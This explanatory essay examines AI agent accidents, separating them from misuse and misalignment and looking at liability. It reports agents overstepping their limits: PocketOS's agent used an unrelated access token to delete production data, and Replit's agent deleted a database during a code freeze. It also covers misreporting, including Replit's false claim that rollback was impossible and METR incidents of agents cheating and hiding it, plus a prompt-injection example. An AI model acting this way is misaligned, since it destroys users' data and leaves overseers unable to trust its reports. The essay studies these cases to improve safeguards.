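# AI agent accidents: serious harm from error rather than misuse or misalignment

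## AI agents and the safety duties placed on their developers

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it take a series of actions without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, prepare loan paperwork and maintain computer systems. An agent with access to something valuable can do damage by mistake. It can misread a situation and use its permissions to act on the misreading, and there may be no safeguard to stop it. The harm is an accident if nobody intended it and the agent was pursuing the aim it had been given but failed through error.

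Governments have begun to place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable models. Lawmakers wrote those duties mostly to address other dangers, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system escaping human control. Whether the duties also cover accidents depends partly on how agents work and on who controls each part of them.

### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It can write a command that deletes a folder, but to run the command it needs extra software, namely tools and the code that connects them to the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this software scaffolding.

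The scaffolding runs a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

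The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, and details that version leaves out can no longer guide later steps.

Some restrictions on the agent are written instructions, and others are limits that software enforces. The prompt for Codex, for example, describes which folders it may write to and when it should ask for permission, but these instructions work only if the model follows them. A sandbox, which keeps commands from reaching anything outside a walled-off area, works even when the model makes mistakes, though only where someone has set one up. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the agent's own command-line tool, while tools supplied by other parties have to enforce their own limits.

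An agent can delete a file or pay an invoice only because someone gave it an account or a key with the right to do so. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies, says that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The agencies warn that organisations often grant agents too many privileges at the design stage. One of their examples is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

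### A harmless task, step by step

Suppose a company's file server is nearly full, and an employee asks an agent to clear out old files that nobody needs. The agent runs under an administrator's account because that was the quickest way to set it up.

On the first pass through the loop, the model requests a list of folders with their sizes and modification dates. The list shows a large folder of tax tables that nobody has changed since 2021, and the model's next output wrongly treats the folder as abandoned. The company's payroll program reads the folder every month, but reading a file does not update its modification date.

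When a chatbot mistakenly gives an employee bad advice, no harm has occurred yet, and the employee might check the advice before acting on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty widely used agents, similarly distinguishes chatbots, which often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, from agents, which can cause harm directly.

The agent could still discover the error at this stage by searching for programs that refer to the folder, checking when it was last opened, or asking the employee. Suppose it does none of these. On the next pass, the model requests a delete command, and the software runs it under the administrator's account, perhaps a second after the wrong belief first appeared. The command reports success because it deleted the folder, so the result does not reveal the mistake. The loop moves on to the next folder. The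 employee eventually reads a message about how much space is free, and payroll fails at the end of the month.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation accident investigation and treat an incident as a chain of causes. The immediate cause is a flaw in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. That flaw in turn results from the agent's design and training and the circumstances in which it was working. In the payroll case, the agent misunderstood what it saw, but the request was also vague, the date was a poor guide to whether anyone used the folder, and the account had far more permissions than the job required. A better model might have checked first, but even a worse model would have done no harm with an account that could not delete anything.

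That account would have been a barrier, which is a safeguard outside the model that stops an error or limits its damage. Other barriers include a rule that a person must confirm every deletion and a recycle bin that keeps files for thirty days. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar safeguards, including human approval at decision points, reversible actions, and a default that an agent stops and refers the matter to a person when it is uncertain. These ideas are old in computing and mostly inexpensive, but it is harder to determine who was responsible for putting them in place.

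### Who controls what

Four parties had some hand in the deletion.

| Party | In the payroll case | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Training, testing before release, how readily the model checks or asks | The server, the account, the payroll program |
| Software supplier | The company that sells the agent product built around the model | The loop, the built-in tools, the default settings for approval and stopping | The model's inner workings; much of what customers connect to it |
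| Deployer | The company with the full server | Credentials, backups, the tasks it hands over | Many of the model's known weaknesses |
| User | The employee | The wording of the request, and any approvals the software asks for | Much of what happens between the request and the final message |

These distinctions are less clear in real products. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and also builds the software around it. HubSpot, a business software company, offers an agent builder called Breeze that runs on OpenAI's models and leaves customers to set up the agents themselves. Staufer and colleagues describe the outcome as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, neither of which can see or control all of the other's part. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about the whole chain, saying that no single organisation controls all of it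 and that users know best what they will do with a system but may know nothing of failures that were familiar further up the chain.

Some parties are better placed than others to prevent an accident, and some fixes belong with the developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that changing the model once can be more reliable than having every downstream company build an overlapping safeguard. A model that has learned to check before deleting helps every customer who uses it, and such a change can reach many agents because nearly all of the thirty in the index ran on just three families of models. But the paper also points out that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The developer never knew that the payroll program existed, and the deployer, who knew or could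 have found out, cannot retrain the model.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to agents the standard economic principle that liability should rest with whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties could each reduce it, exempting any one of them entirely encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. The paper finds current arrangements poor by this standard. The person who approved the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error may not be, and no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who is liable for failures in each part of an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes treating the system as a stack of layers and assigning liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer in which it occurred. That is sensible when a failure occurs in one layer, but the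 payroll accident involved failures in at least three places: the model's judgement, the product's default settings and the administrator's account.

*Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports a study by the researcher Treude of fourteen policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers' terms consistently gave users the rights to the output and responsibility for its correctness, legality and consequences. Such terms suit a tool that a programmer watches closely, but become less suitable the more an agent plans and carries out by itself. In Singapore, the government's updated guidance now distinguishes what platform providers should do from what system providers and app developers should do, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* (2026).

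### What agents now do

Agents have gone furthest in software. In *Agentic AI*, a September survey of agents in everyday business use, Trent (2026) describes coding agents that take a reported problem, change several files in an isolated copy of the system, run the tests and submit the result for review. Others set up computing infrastructure. Customer support accounts for a large share of the remaining business use, followed by insurance claims and internal IT. Trent finds that fully unattended operation is still rare.

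Reports from finance and industry look similar. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, published in November, Lorica (2026) describes how two companies use agents. At Duke Energy, an American power company, agents coordinate the engineering simulations behind grid planning, and engineers make the decisions. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and bank staff answer for the final analysis. Panchal (2026), in *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor*, lists quoting, scheduling and quality reporting as jobs for agents. Panchal writes as a vendor, and Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

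On these accounts, agents mostly prepare the work and people decide. This offers only limited reassurance, because someone who signs off a memo at the end of a chain of seventy agents sees only what the chain passed along. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that six of the thirty products they studied had agents that could start on a trigger, such as an incoming email, and run without any human involvement. For four products, they could find no documented way to stop the agent. In May 2026, the six cyber agencies wrote that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but advised organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If their description is accurate, some organisations are already going beyond that advice.

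### Frameworks and kinds of duty

The safety duties placed on AI developers usually apply only to those who build frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose models, and laws often define them by the computing power used to train them.

The central safety document for developers is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer states how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Much of the thinking is "if-then", meaning that if tests show a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the developer adds stronger safeguards or holds the model back. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of what they contained was voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

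Staufer and colleagues found that the safety reports OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish about their models similarly concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, and that only four of the thirty products had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. This is a serious limitation in assessing accident risk. The payroll failure came from the combination of a model, a tool and an account, and a test of the model alone would include neither the account nor the payroll program.

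Legal duties differ in which harms they cover. For example, an agent might mistakenly delete a folder belonging to a company that schedules power stations, blacking out a region for a week. An enumerated duty applies only to harm caused in the ways the law lists. If the list consists of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the duty does not cover the blackout, however many people it hurts. An outcome-based duty applies when the harm reaches a certain size, measured in deaths or damage for instance, so it would cover the blackout whatever the cause. Outcome-based duties give developers much more work, because they must identify every way their model might contribute to a disaster rather than test for the listed ones. Some rules combine the two approaches. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers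 of the most capable models must always assess, and also requires them to look for others that meet general tests of scale and impact.

Duties also differ in who has the burden of proof. Companies can sell many products until a regulator or an injured customer shows that they are dangerous. Under an affirmative safety duty, the developer must show that its system is safe, much as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. A lack of evidence then counts against the developer. The European code partly takes this approach, because a developer that follows it must judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty, before deployment. But an affirmative duty can be narrow, since a law might require proof of safety against weapons misuse but none about mistaken deletions.

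*Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists who might be to blame when an agent carries out a harmful request: the agent itself, the owner who never set up access controls, the makers of the software that gave it unrestricted access, and the provider whose training left the model open to such a failure. Much the same parties might be to blame in the power-station version of the deletion, where nobody wished anyone harm. Who has to prevent serious harm when an agent makes a mistake while doing what it was asked to do?

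## How an accident differs from misuse, misalignment and structural risk

Making a company responsible for preventing mistakes requires first deciding which harms are mistakes. An agent that deletes a folder because it misread a date causes the same loss as one that deletes it against a direct order. Two prominent classifications of AI risk set the boundary between such cases differently, and neither was designed mainly for ordinary accidents.

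### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, considers how very capable AI could seriously harm humanity. It sorts the risks by who, if anyone, means harm, rather than by subject, such as hacking or loss of control. The paper does this to group risks that call for similar safeguards, since safeguards against a malicious person look very different from those against a malicious machine.

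In misuse, someone deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, so "the user is an adversary". In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. An accident has no adversary. The AI system "causes harm without realizing it" because the real world is complex. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no change to a single person or system would have prevented the harm.

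This scheme depends heavily on what the AI "knows", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They ask whether the reason for a harmful output was intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic reason is one the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training, even if the model could never state it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. If a loan-screening model marks down applicants from a minority group, the reason is intrinsic. Shah and colleagues count that as misalignment, even though very few people would say the model was scheming.

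This test does not clearly classify the payroll deletion. The agent had no information about the payroll program, which is an extrinsic reason. But its tendencies to treat an old modification date as a sign of neglect and to delete before asking presumably came from its training, so a strict reader could call the whole episode misalignment. The paper also classifies an AI system's advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza as a mistake. The system had taken sarcasm seriously, which seems at least as much a flaw in the model as a lack of information. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas overlap and leave gaps.

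The broad meaning is useful, though. If misalignment is a property of the model, engineers can look for it by examining the model. But a mistake can depend on facts outside the model. Studying the agent that runs a power grid, for example, would not reveal the condition of a transmission line. Shah and colleagues expect agents to face this problem often. Hospital staff pass on much important information by word of mouth, so an agent that sees only the digital records may decide badly. An agent that keeps splitting a job into smaller parts can also lose track of the job's purpose.

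The paper also requires that a mistake come from a fairly short sequence of outputs, during which the surrounding circumstances stay roughly the same. That fits a single delete command, but it fits less well if an agent misfiles invoices for six months. The paper then sets mistakes aside, on the view that ordinary safety engineering can mostly deal with them.

### "Malfunction" in the International AI Safety Report

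Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their malfunctions category covers reliability challenges and loss of control, so it includes both a coding agent that introduces a bug and an AI system that nobody can ever bring back under control.

Bengio and colleagues cover loss of control and reliability in separate chapters and clearly distinguish them. Loss of control means that regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and it would take much greater abilities than today's systems have. Reliability means the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends. This definition doesn't depend on what the system knew, so if an agent today knowingly ignored an instruction and did modest damage, Bengio and colleagues would apparently treat that as a reliability problem. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment.

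The reliability chapter also includes failures in which groups of agents interfere with each other, which DeepMind would classify differently. It lists them alongside invented facts, poor reasoning, trouble with unfamiliar inputs and mistakes in using tools. The multi-agent failures don't fit under systemic risks, because Bengio and colleagues use that heading for effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

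"Malfunction" is a risky word to use in a law or policy, because a government could spend its whole budget for AI malfunctions on loss of control and do nothing about agents that delete the wrong records.

### Three conditions for an accident

A useful definition of an accident has to be narrower than "malfunction", and it should not depend on DeepMind's unusually broad sense of knowing. It can consist of three conditions:

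1. Nobody intends the harm. This includes the user, the developer, the deployer and any outsider.
2. The agent is pursuing the aim that its user or deployer gave it.
3. The harm comes from an error by the agent: a false belief, a missing skill or a check that it failed to make.

An agent counts as knowing a relevant fact or rule if it had it available and took it into account when it acted. A bad habit from training can therefore cause an accident, even where Shah and colleagues might call it misalignment. Missing barriers help explain why an error did damage, but they are not part of the definition of an accident, because an agent without barriers does no harm until something goes wrong.

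Some invented cases show where these conditions come under strain.

An engineer asks an agent to reset the test copy of a customer database. The live database has almost the same name, and the agent wipes it by mistake. This is a clear accident, though it might not meet the third condition if the agent had some warning. Suppose the word "production", the usual term for a live system, appeared when the agent connected. If the agent overlooked the word, it failed to make a check. If it wrote in its reasoning that this might be the live database and that checking would take too long, it knowingly took a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to error.

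An agent comparing prices for office supplies opens a web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the company's supplier list to an outside address, and it does so. This fails the first condition for an accident, because whoever planted the instruction wanted the list. It may fail the second too, because the agent has replaced its user's aim with a stranger's. Bengio and colleagues treat this technique, called prompt injection, as a deliberate attack, although they describe it in the reliability chapter. The case is best described as misuse by an outsider, although it does not quite match DeepMind's definition of misuse, in which the user gives the harmful instruction.

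The agent can make the same error when no one is acting maliciously. Suppose the page is an honest installation guide that tells readers to delete an old settings folder. The agent was asked only to summarise the guide, but it deletes the folder. It has again mistaken something it read for an order, and this time the result is an accident. A limit on what the agent could send or delete would have helped in both cases.

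Five investment funds each have an agent with instructions to sell if a share's price falls by a set amount. One fund sells for ordinary reasons. The price drops, a second fund's agent sells as instructed, that sale sets off a third, and soon the market has crashed. This case fails the third condition because every agent did its job correctly. It fits DeepMind's structural category in that no single agent is at fault. But Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks as developing slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them, and a crash may take minutes. Their scheme doesn't seem to cover fast collective failures.

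Such cases are better left out of the definition of an accident, because no agent made an error. But Bengio and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time. If all five agents had misread the same news story and sold, there would have been five accidents with a common cause.

The owner of a small firm gives an agent the administrator password because setting up a restricted account would take an afternoon. Months later, the agent misunderstands a request and erases the customer records. The agent made an error while doing its job, so the second and third conditions hold. The first is less clear, because the owner did not want to lose the records but accepted a danger that any competent technician could have described. This is an accident under the definition, but some people would object to the word because it seems to excuse the owner.

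### Does "accident" hide negligence?

The AI researcher David Krueger made that objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a short post about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Krueger argued that "misuse" wrongly suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants, and that "accident" wrongly suggests something nobody could have predicted, which excuses people who should have known better. Krueger instead expected companies under commercial pressure to negligently release dangerous systems, as they would in any industry that can leave others to bear the damage.

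Most of the replies were about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, answered that the word tends to invite blame in discussions of products. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. He thought "structural", by contrast, sounded as if no one in particular had done wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with obvious risks that nobody had dealt with, which is nearly Krueger's own description of the problem.

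Others were more sympathetic to Krueger. Seb Farquhar took Krueger to mean that negligent but unintended events might account for most of the existential risk, and placed such events somewhere between accident and misuse. Olivier Coutu pointed out that road-safety specialists are dropping the word "accident" because it sounds like an excuse. But nobody found a good replacement. When one commenter suggested "recklessness", Rob Bensinger replied that researchers would not feel reckless, and so would conclude that the warning was not about them.

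Krueger called Shah's argument a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when the real problem is the incentives to be careless. Krueger also explained that the main objection was to pairing "accident" with "misuse", as if every harm had to be one or the other.

Krueger's critics have the better case about the word "accident". Engineers and investigators have long used it for harm that nobody wanted, while still asking who was careless. The definition above works the same way, so the owner who handed over the administrator password can be thoroughly to blame for an accident. Krueger is right about incentives, because the owner saved an afternoon by handing over the password while the customers bore much of the risk.

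Krueger also argued in the comments that a known side effect is not an accident, which is a harder objection to answer. Suppose a bank knows that its agent wrongly closes one account in every thousand it handles, and lets it handle a million. The bank can expect about a thousand wrongful closures, and it has chosen that total even though it doesn't want any individual closure. Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" covers only outcomes that people seek or also those they can predict. The first condition has to use the narrower meaning. Otherwise, a deployer's errors would stop counting as accidents if it measured its error rate honestly, while the errors of a deployer that never measured anything would still count. The bank's closures are therefore still accidents, but its knowledge counts against it when someone decides who should pay.

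### Agents that knew the rule

An agent that breaks a rule it knows about raises a different problem. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to get a failing set of tests to pass and tells it to stay away from the payment server. The agent finds that it cannot finish without data from that server, notes the ban in its reasoning, and logs in anyway. Nobody intended harm, and in a sense the agent was still doing its job. But staying off the server was part of the job, so it is doubtful that the case meets the second condition. It fails the third because the agent was not mistaken about anything, so this is misalignment, even though the agent only wanted to finish its task.

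METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects incidents in which agents acted clearly against what their users intended. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contained 44 by mid-2026. METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the limits its user intended, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deception covers whatever the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

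Both elements were present in 25 of the 44 incidents. Concealment helps distinguish these incidents from accidents because it is good evidence that the agent knew what it was doing. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy has no reason to hide what it did. The other 19 incidents lacked at least one element, and some of those must have been harder to judge. In five cases the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on a closer look. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

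According to METR, these agents regularly overstepped or deceived when faced with hard tasks, in order to finish or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. Much of the misalignment on record therefore looks like cutting corners, and it closely resembles accidents. A permission limit that stops an agent from wiping the wrong database by mistake will often also stop one that is ignoring a rule. But a legal duty might cover only one of these cases. If the law held developers responsible for misalignment but not for error, they would have a reason to describe any doubtful incident as an honest mistake.

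The 44 incidents are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than a hundred cases of cheating, and two came from anonymous companies. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from safety reports that Anthropic published with its models. That probably reflects Anthropic's willingness to publish more than how its agents compare with others. METR used an AI model to place incidents within its severity levels, and often had only a brief public description of the incident. It also warned that companies might have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

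Later disclosures give that warning some support. In September 2026 OpenAI published six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It added four in October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). All ten came after METR's count of 44.

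Public discussion has mostly focused on this kind of incident. In late September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president argued that policymakers need reliable facts about the observed behavior of AI systems. That is surely right, but looking for "rogue" agents and "attacks" is a poor way to find accidents. METR's catalogue deliberately leaves out honest errors, so a reader who took it for a list of everything that goes wrong with agents would conclude that error hardly matters.

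Broader collections of incidents give less information about causes. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 1,566 as overeagerness, and one complaint can carry several labels. It rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the labels mostly describe what an agent did rather than why. "Destructive action" would cover both an agent that mistook one database for another and an agent that ignored an order to leave a database alone.

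### Can anyone measure the border?

It would be useful to have a test that separated accidents from misalignment without any argument about what an agent knew. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), working mainly through Anthropic's research fellowship, tried something close to this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether AI models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they behave inconsistently.

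Their method starts from a standard formula in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

When a model attempts the same task repeatedly, bias is the part of its error that stays the same and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, a ratio that runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the model makes the same error every time, and at 1 its errors have no consistent direction.

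Suppose two coding agents each attempt a problem many times, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. The first agent always passes the same five tests and always fails the other five. The second has an even chance of passing each test on any attempt. Both average five out of ten, so the average score can't distinguish them. The first agent's errors never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0. For the second agent, each test contributes 0.25 of squared bias and 0.25 of variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

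Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems and a set of questions about AI safety. For multiple choice, they replaced the squared distances with a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, but the idea is the same. They mainly tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in several sizes.

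On every task, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could have explained this, because harder questions need longer reasoning. The team therefore split attempts at the same question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer attempts were still markedly more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

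The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the size of these models increased, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it steadily.

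Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, accidents deserve more attention than they get. The evidence is limited, however. The models tested date from 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026. The method also needs a known right answer, such as a correct option or a passed test, and most of an agent's work has none. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks did not involve badly chosen training goals, and they worry that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. METR's agents, which cheated to appear to have finished, resemble what such rewards might produce.

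Treating bias as misalignment and variance as accident also misclassifies some cases. The agent that deleted the payroll folder might do so on all 30 of 30 attempts because it always reads the old date the same way. Its error would be pure bias, but it would still be an accident. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule on three of 30 attempts would show plenty of variance, but those breaches would not be accidents. Error-incoherence measures whether an error repeats, not whether the agent knew what it was doing.

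After an incident, investigators could rerun the agent 30 times in a copy of the situation. If it deleted the folder only twice, a settled goal of deleting folders would be a poor explanation. If it did so every time, they would have to read its reasoning to find out whether it had considered the rule. METR found that the most advanced models it studied still worked through hard tasks in ordinary language, so their reasoning is likely to be informative. For this, investigators need the agent's logs and a record of the system as it was before the agent changed it.

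Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because an action such as deleting a database takes effect the first time. It could compare several plans before acting, but that would help prevent only accidents caused by errors that vary between plans. If the agent misreads the date every time, every plan will contain the same error.

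## Recorded accidents in live systems

Companies seldom publish the evidence, above all the agent's logs, needed to decide whether a real incident meets the three conditions for an accident. Most of what outsiders know comes from angry customers, the suppliers they blame, and journalists with unnamed sources. The best-documented case is unusual because both the customer and the supplier wrote detailed accounts of it.

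### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software lets car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy where mistakes should not reach customers. The next day, the company's founder, Crane, described what happened in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

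The agent ran into a credential mismatch, roughly a login the system would not accept. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found the access token it needed, a string of characters that works like a key, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it allowed every operation on the account, including deletion. The agent sent one command, which in nine seconds deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the live customer database and its backups.

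Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively a master key. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, a safeguard that would have prevented the loss. But the agent used the API, the interface through which programs send commands, which deleted volumes immediately without confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out their commands exactly. That is reasonable for a script written and tested beforehand, but much less so for an agent that decides each step as it goes.

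By Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were because PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup that lacked every newer booking. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent PocketOS customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed in the database.

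Crane wrote all this while the data still seemed lost, and many people know only that version. But on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for events such as a data centre failure, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

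PocketOS was somewhat lucky to get its data back. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data to a command run inside the database asked for the same recovery. The reply called this a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. If the PocketOS agent had emptied the database with a command like that, the data might not have been recoverable.

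The case probably meets all three conditions. Nobody wanted the data deleted, the agent was trying to do its assigned work, and it apparently believed the volume belonged only to the test copy. Its use of the token is more troubling, because taking it from an unrelated file somewhat resembles METR's "overreach", although neither account mentions an order not to use it. Crane also says the agent broke explicit safety rules. The rule the agent later quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. Another rule was never to guess, which is hard for an agent to follow if it hasn't noticed that it is guessing.

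### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane's post drew so much attention partly because of the agent's reply when Crane asked it to explain itself. The agent listed the principles it had violated and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had acted without permission. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing".

But the model generated the confession the same way as its other output, by producing text that fitted the conversation so far, which ended with a question from a user whose database had just been deleted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes much the same point, and adds that earlier studies found agents can behave sycophantically to appease a user. Some of the confession may well be true, and investigators could check parts of it against the log, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before sending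 the command. But the confession is not evidence of motive. Any text the model wrote while deciding to delete the volume would be much better evidence, and Crane's post does not include any.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app with an agent from Replit, which sells an AI coding platform. He had been working with the agent for nine days, according to an interview-based article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, when it deleted a live database of business executives' contact details. It did so during a code freeze, an order to change nothing.

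According to Tom's Hardware, the agent later wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score its behaviour on a scale of data catastrophes, it gave itself 95 out of 100. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, as he wrote in posts that LatestLY reproduced. The agent's mistake about what its own platform could do is a reason not to rely on its claim that it panicked.

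The agent could reach the live database while developing the app, and the freeze seems to have been only a written instruction. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving the rollback system and building a planning-only mode for the agent. These are all software limits rather than further instructions.

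The Replit case is harder to classify than the PocketOS case because the agent had been ordered to freeze changes. If it took the order into account and went ahead anyway, the case is misalignment. But after nine days of work, the order might have dropped out of the text the model was reading, or the model might not have recognised its command as a change to the live system. Either would make the case an accident. The public evidence does not show which of these happened, and the agent's statement that it broke the rule does not help much.

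### Deleted home folders, July 2026

The clearest accident on record is more technical. Soon after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, developers complained of missing files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reported three separate complaints about one of them, Sol. One came from the investor Matt Shumer, who wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*).

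OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux investigated a handful of these reports and explained the most common cause in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). A setting called HOME stores the location of a user's personal folder. The model tried to change HOME to point to a temporary working folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to the machine without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions.

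Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", which is a convenient description for OpenAI, but the mechanism is specific enough for outsiders to test. It also fits all three conditions, because the agent was creating and removing a scratch folder as part of its work and was wrong about which folder it was removing. The explanation may not cover every complaint. Gil also mentions a Brazilian developer who said that Sol had deleted an entire production database, and a mistake about a home folder would not normally do that.

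### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Large companies rarely disclose such incidents voluntarily, and the best-known case at one of them became public through a leak. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was down for 13 hours. Four people described the incident to the Financial Times, and The Decoder summarised its report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

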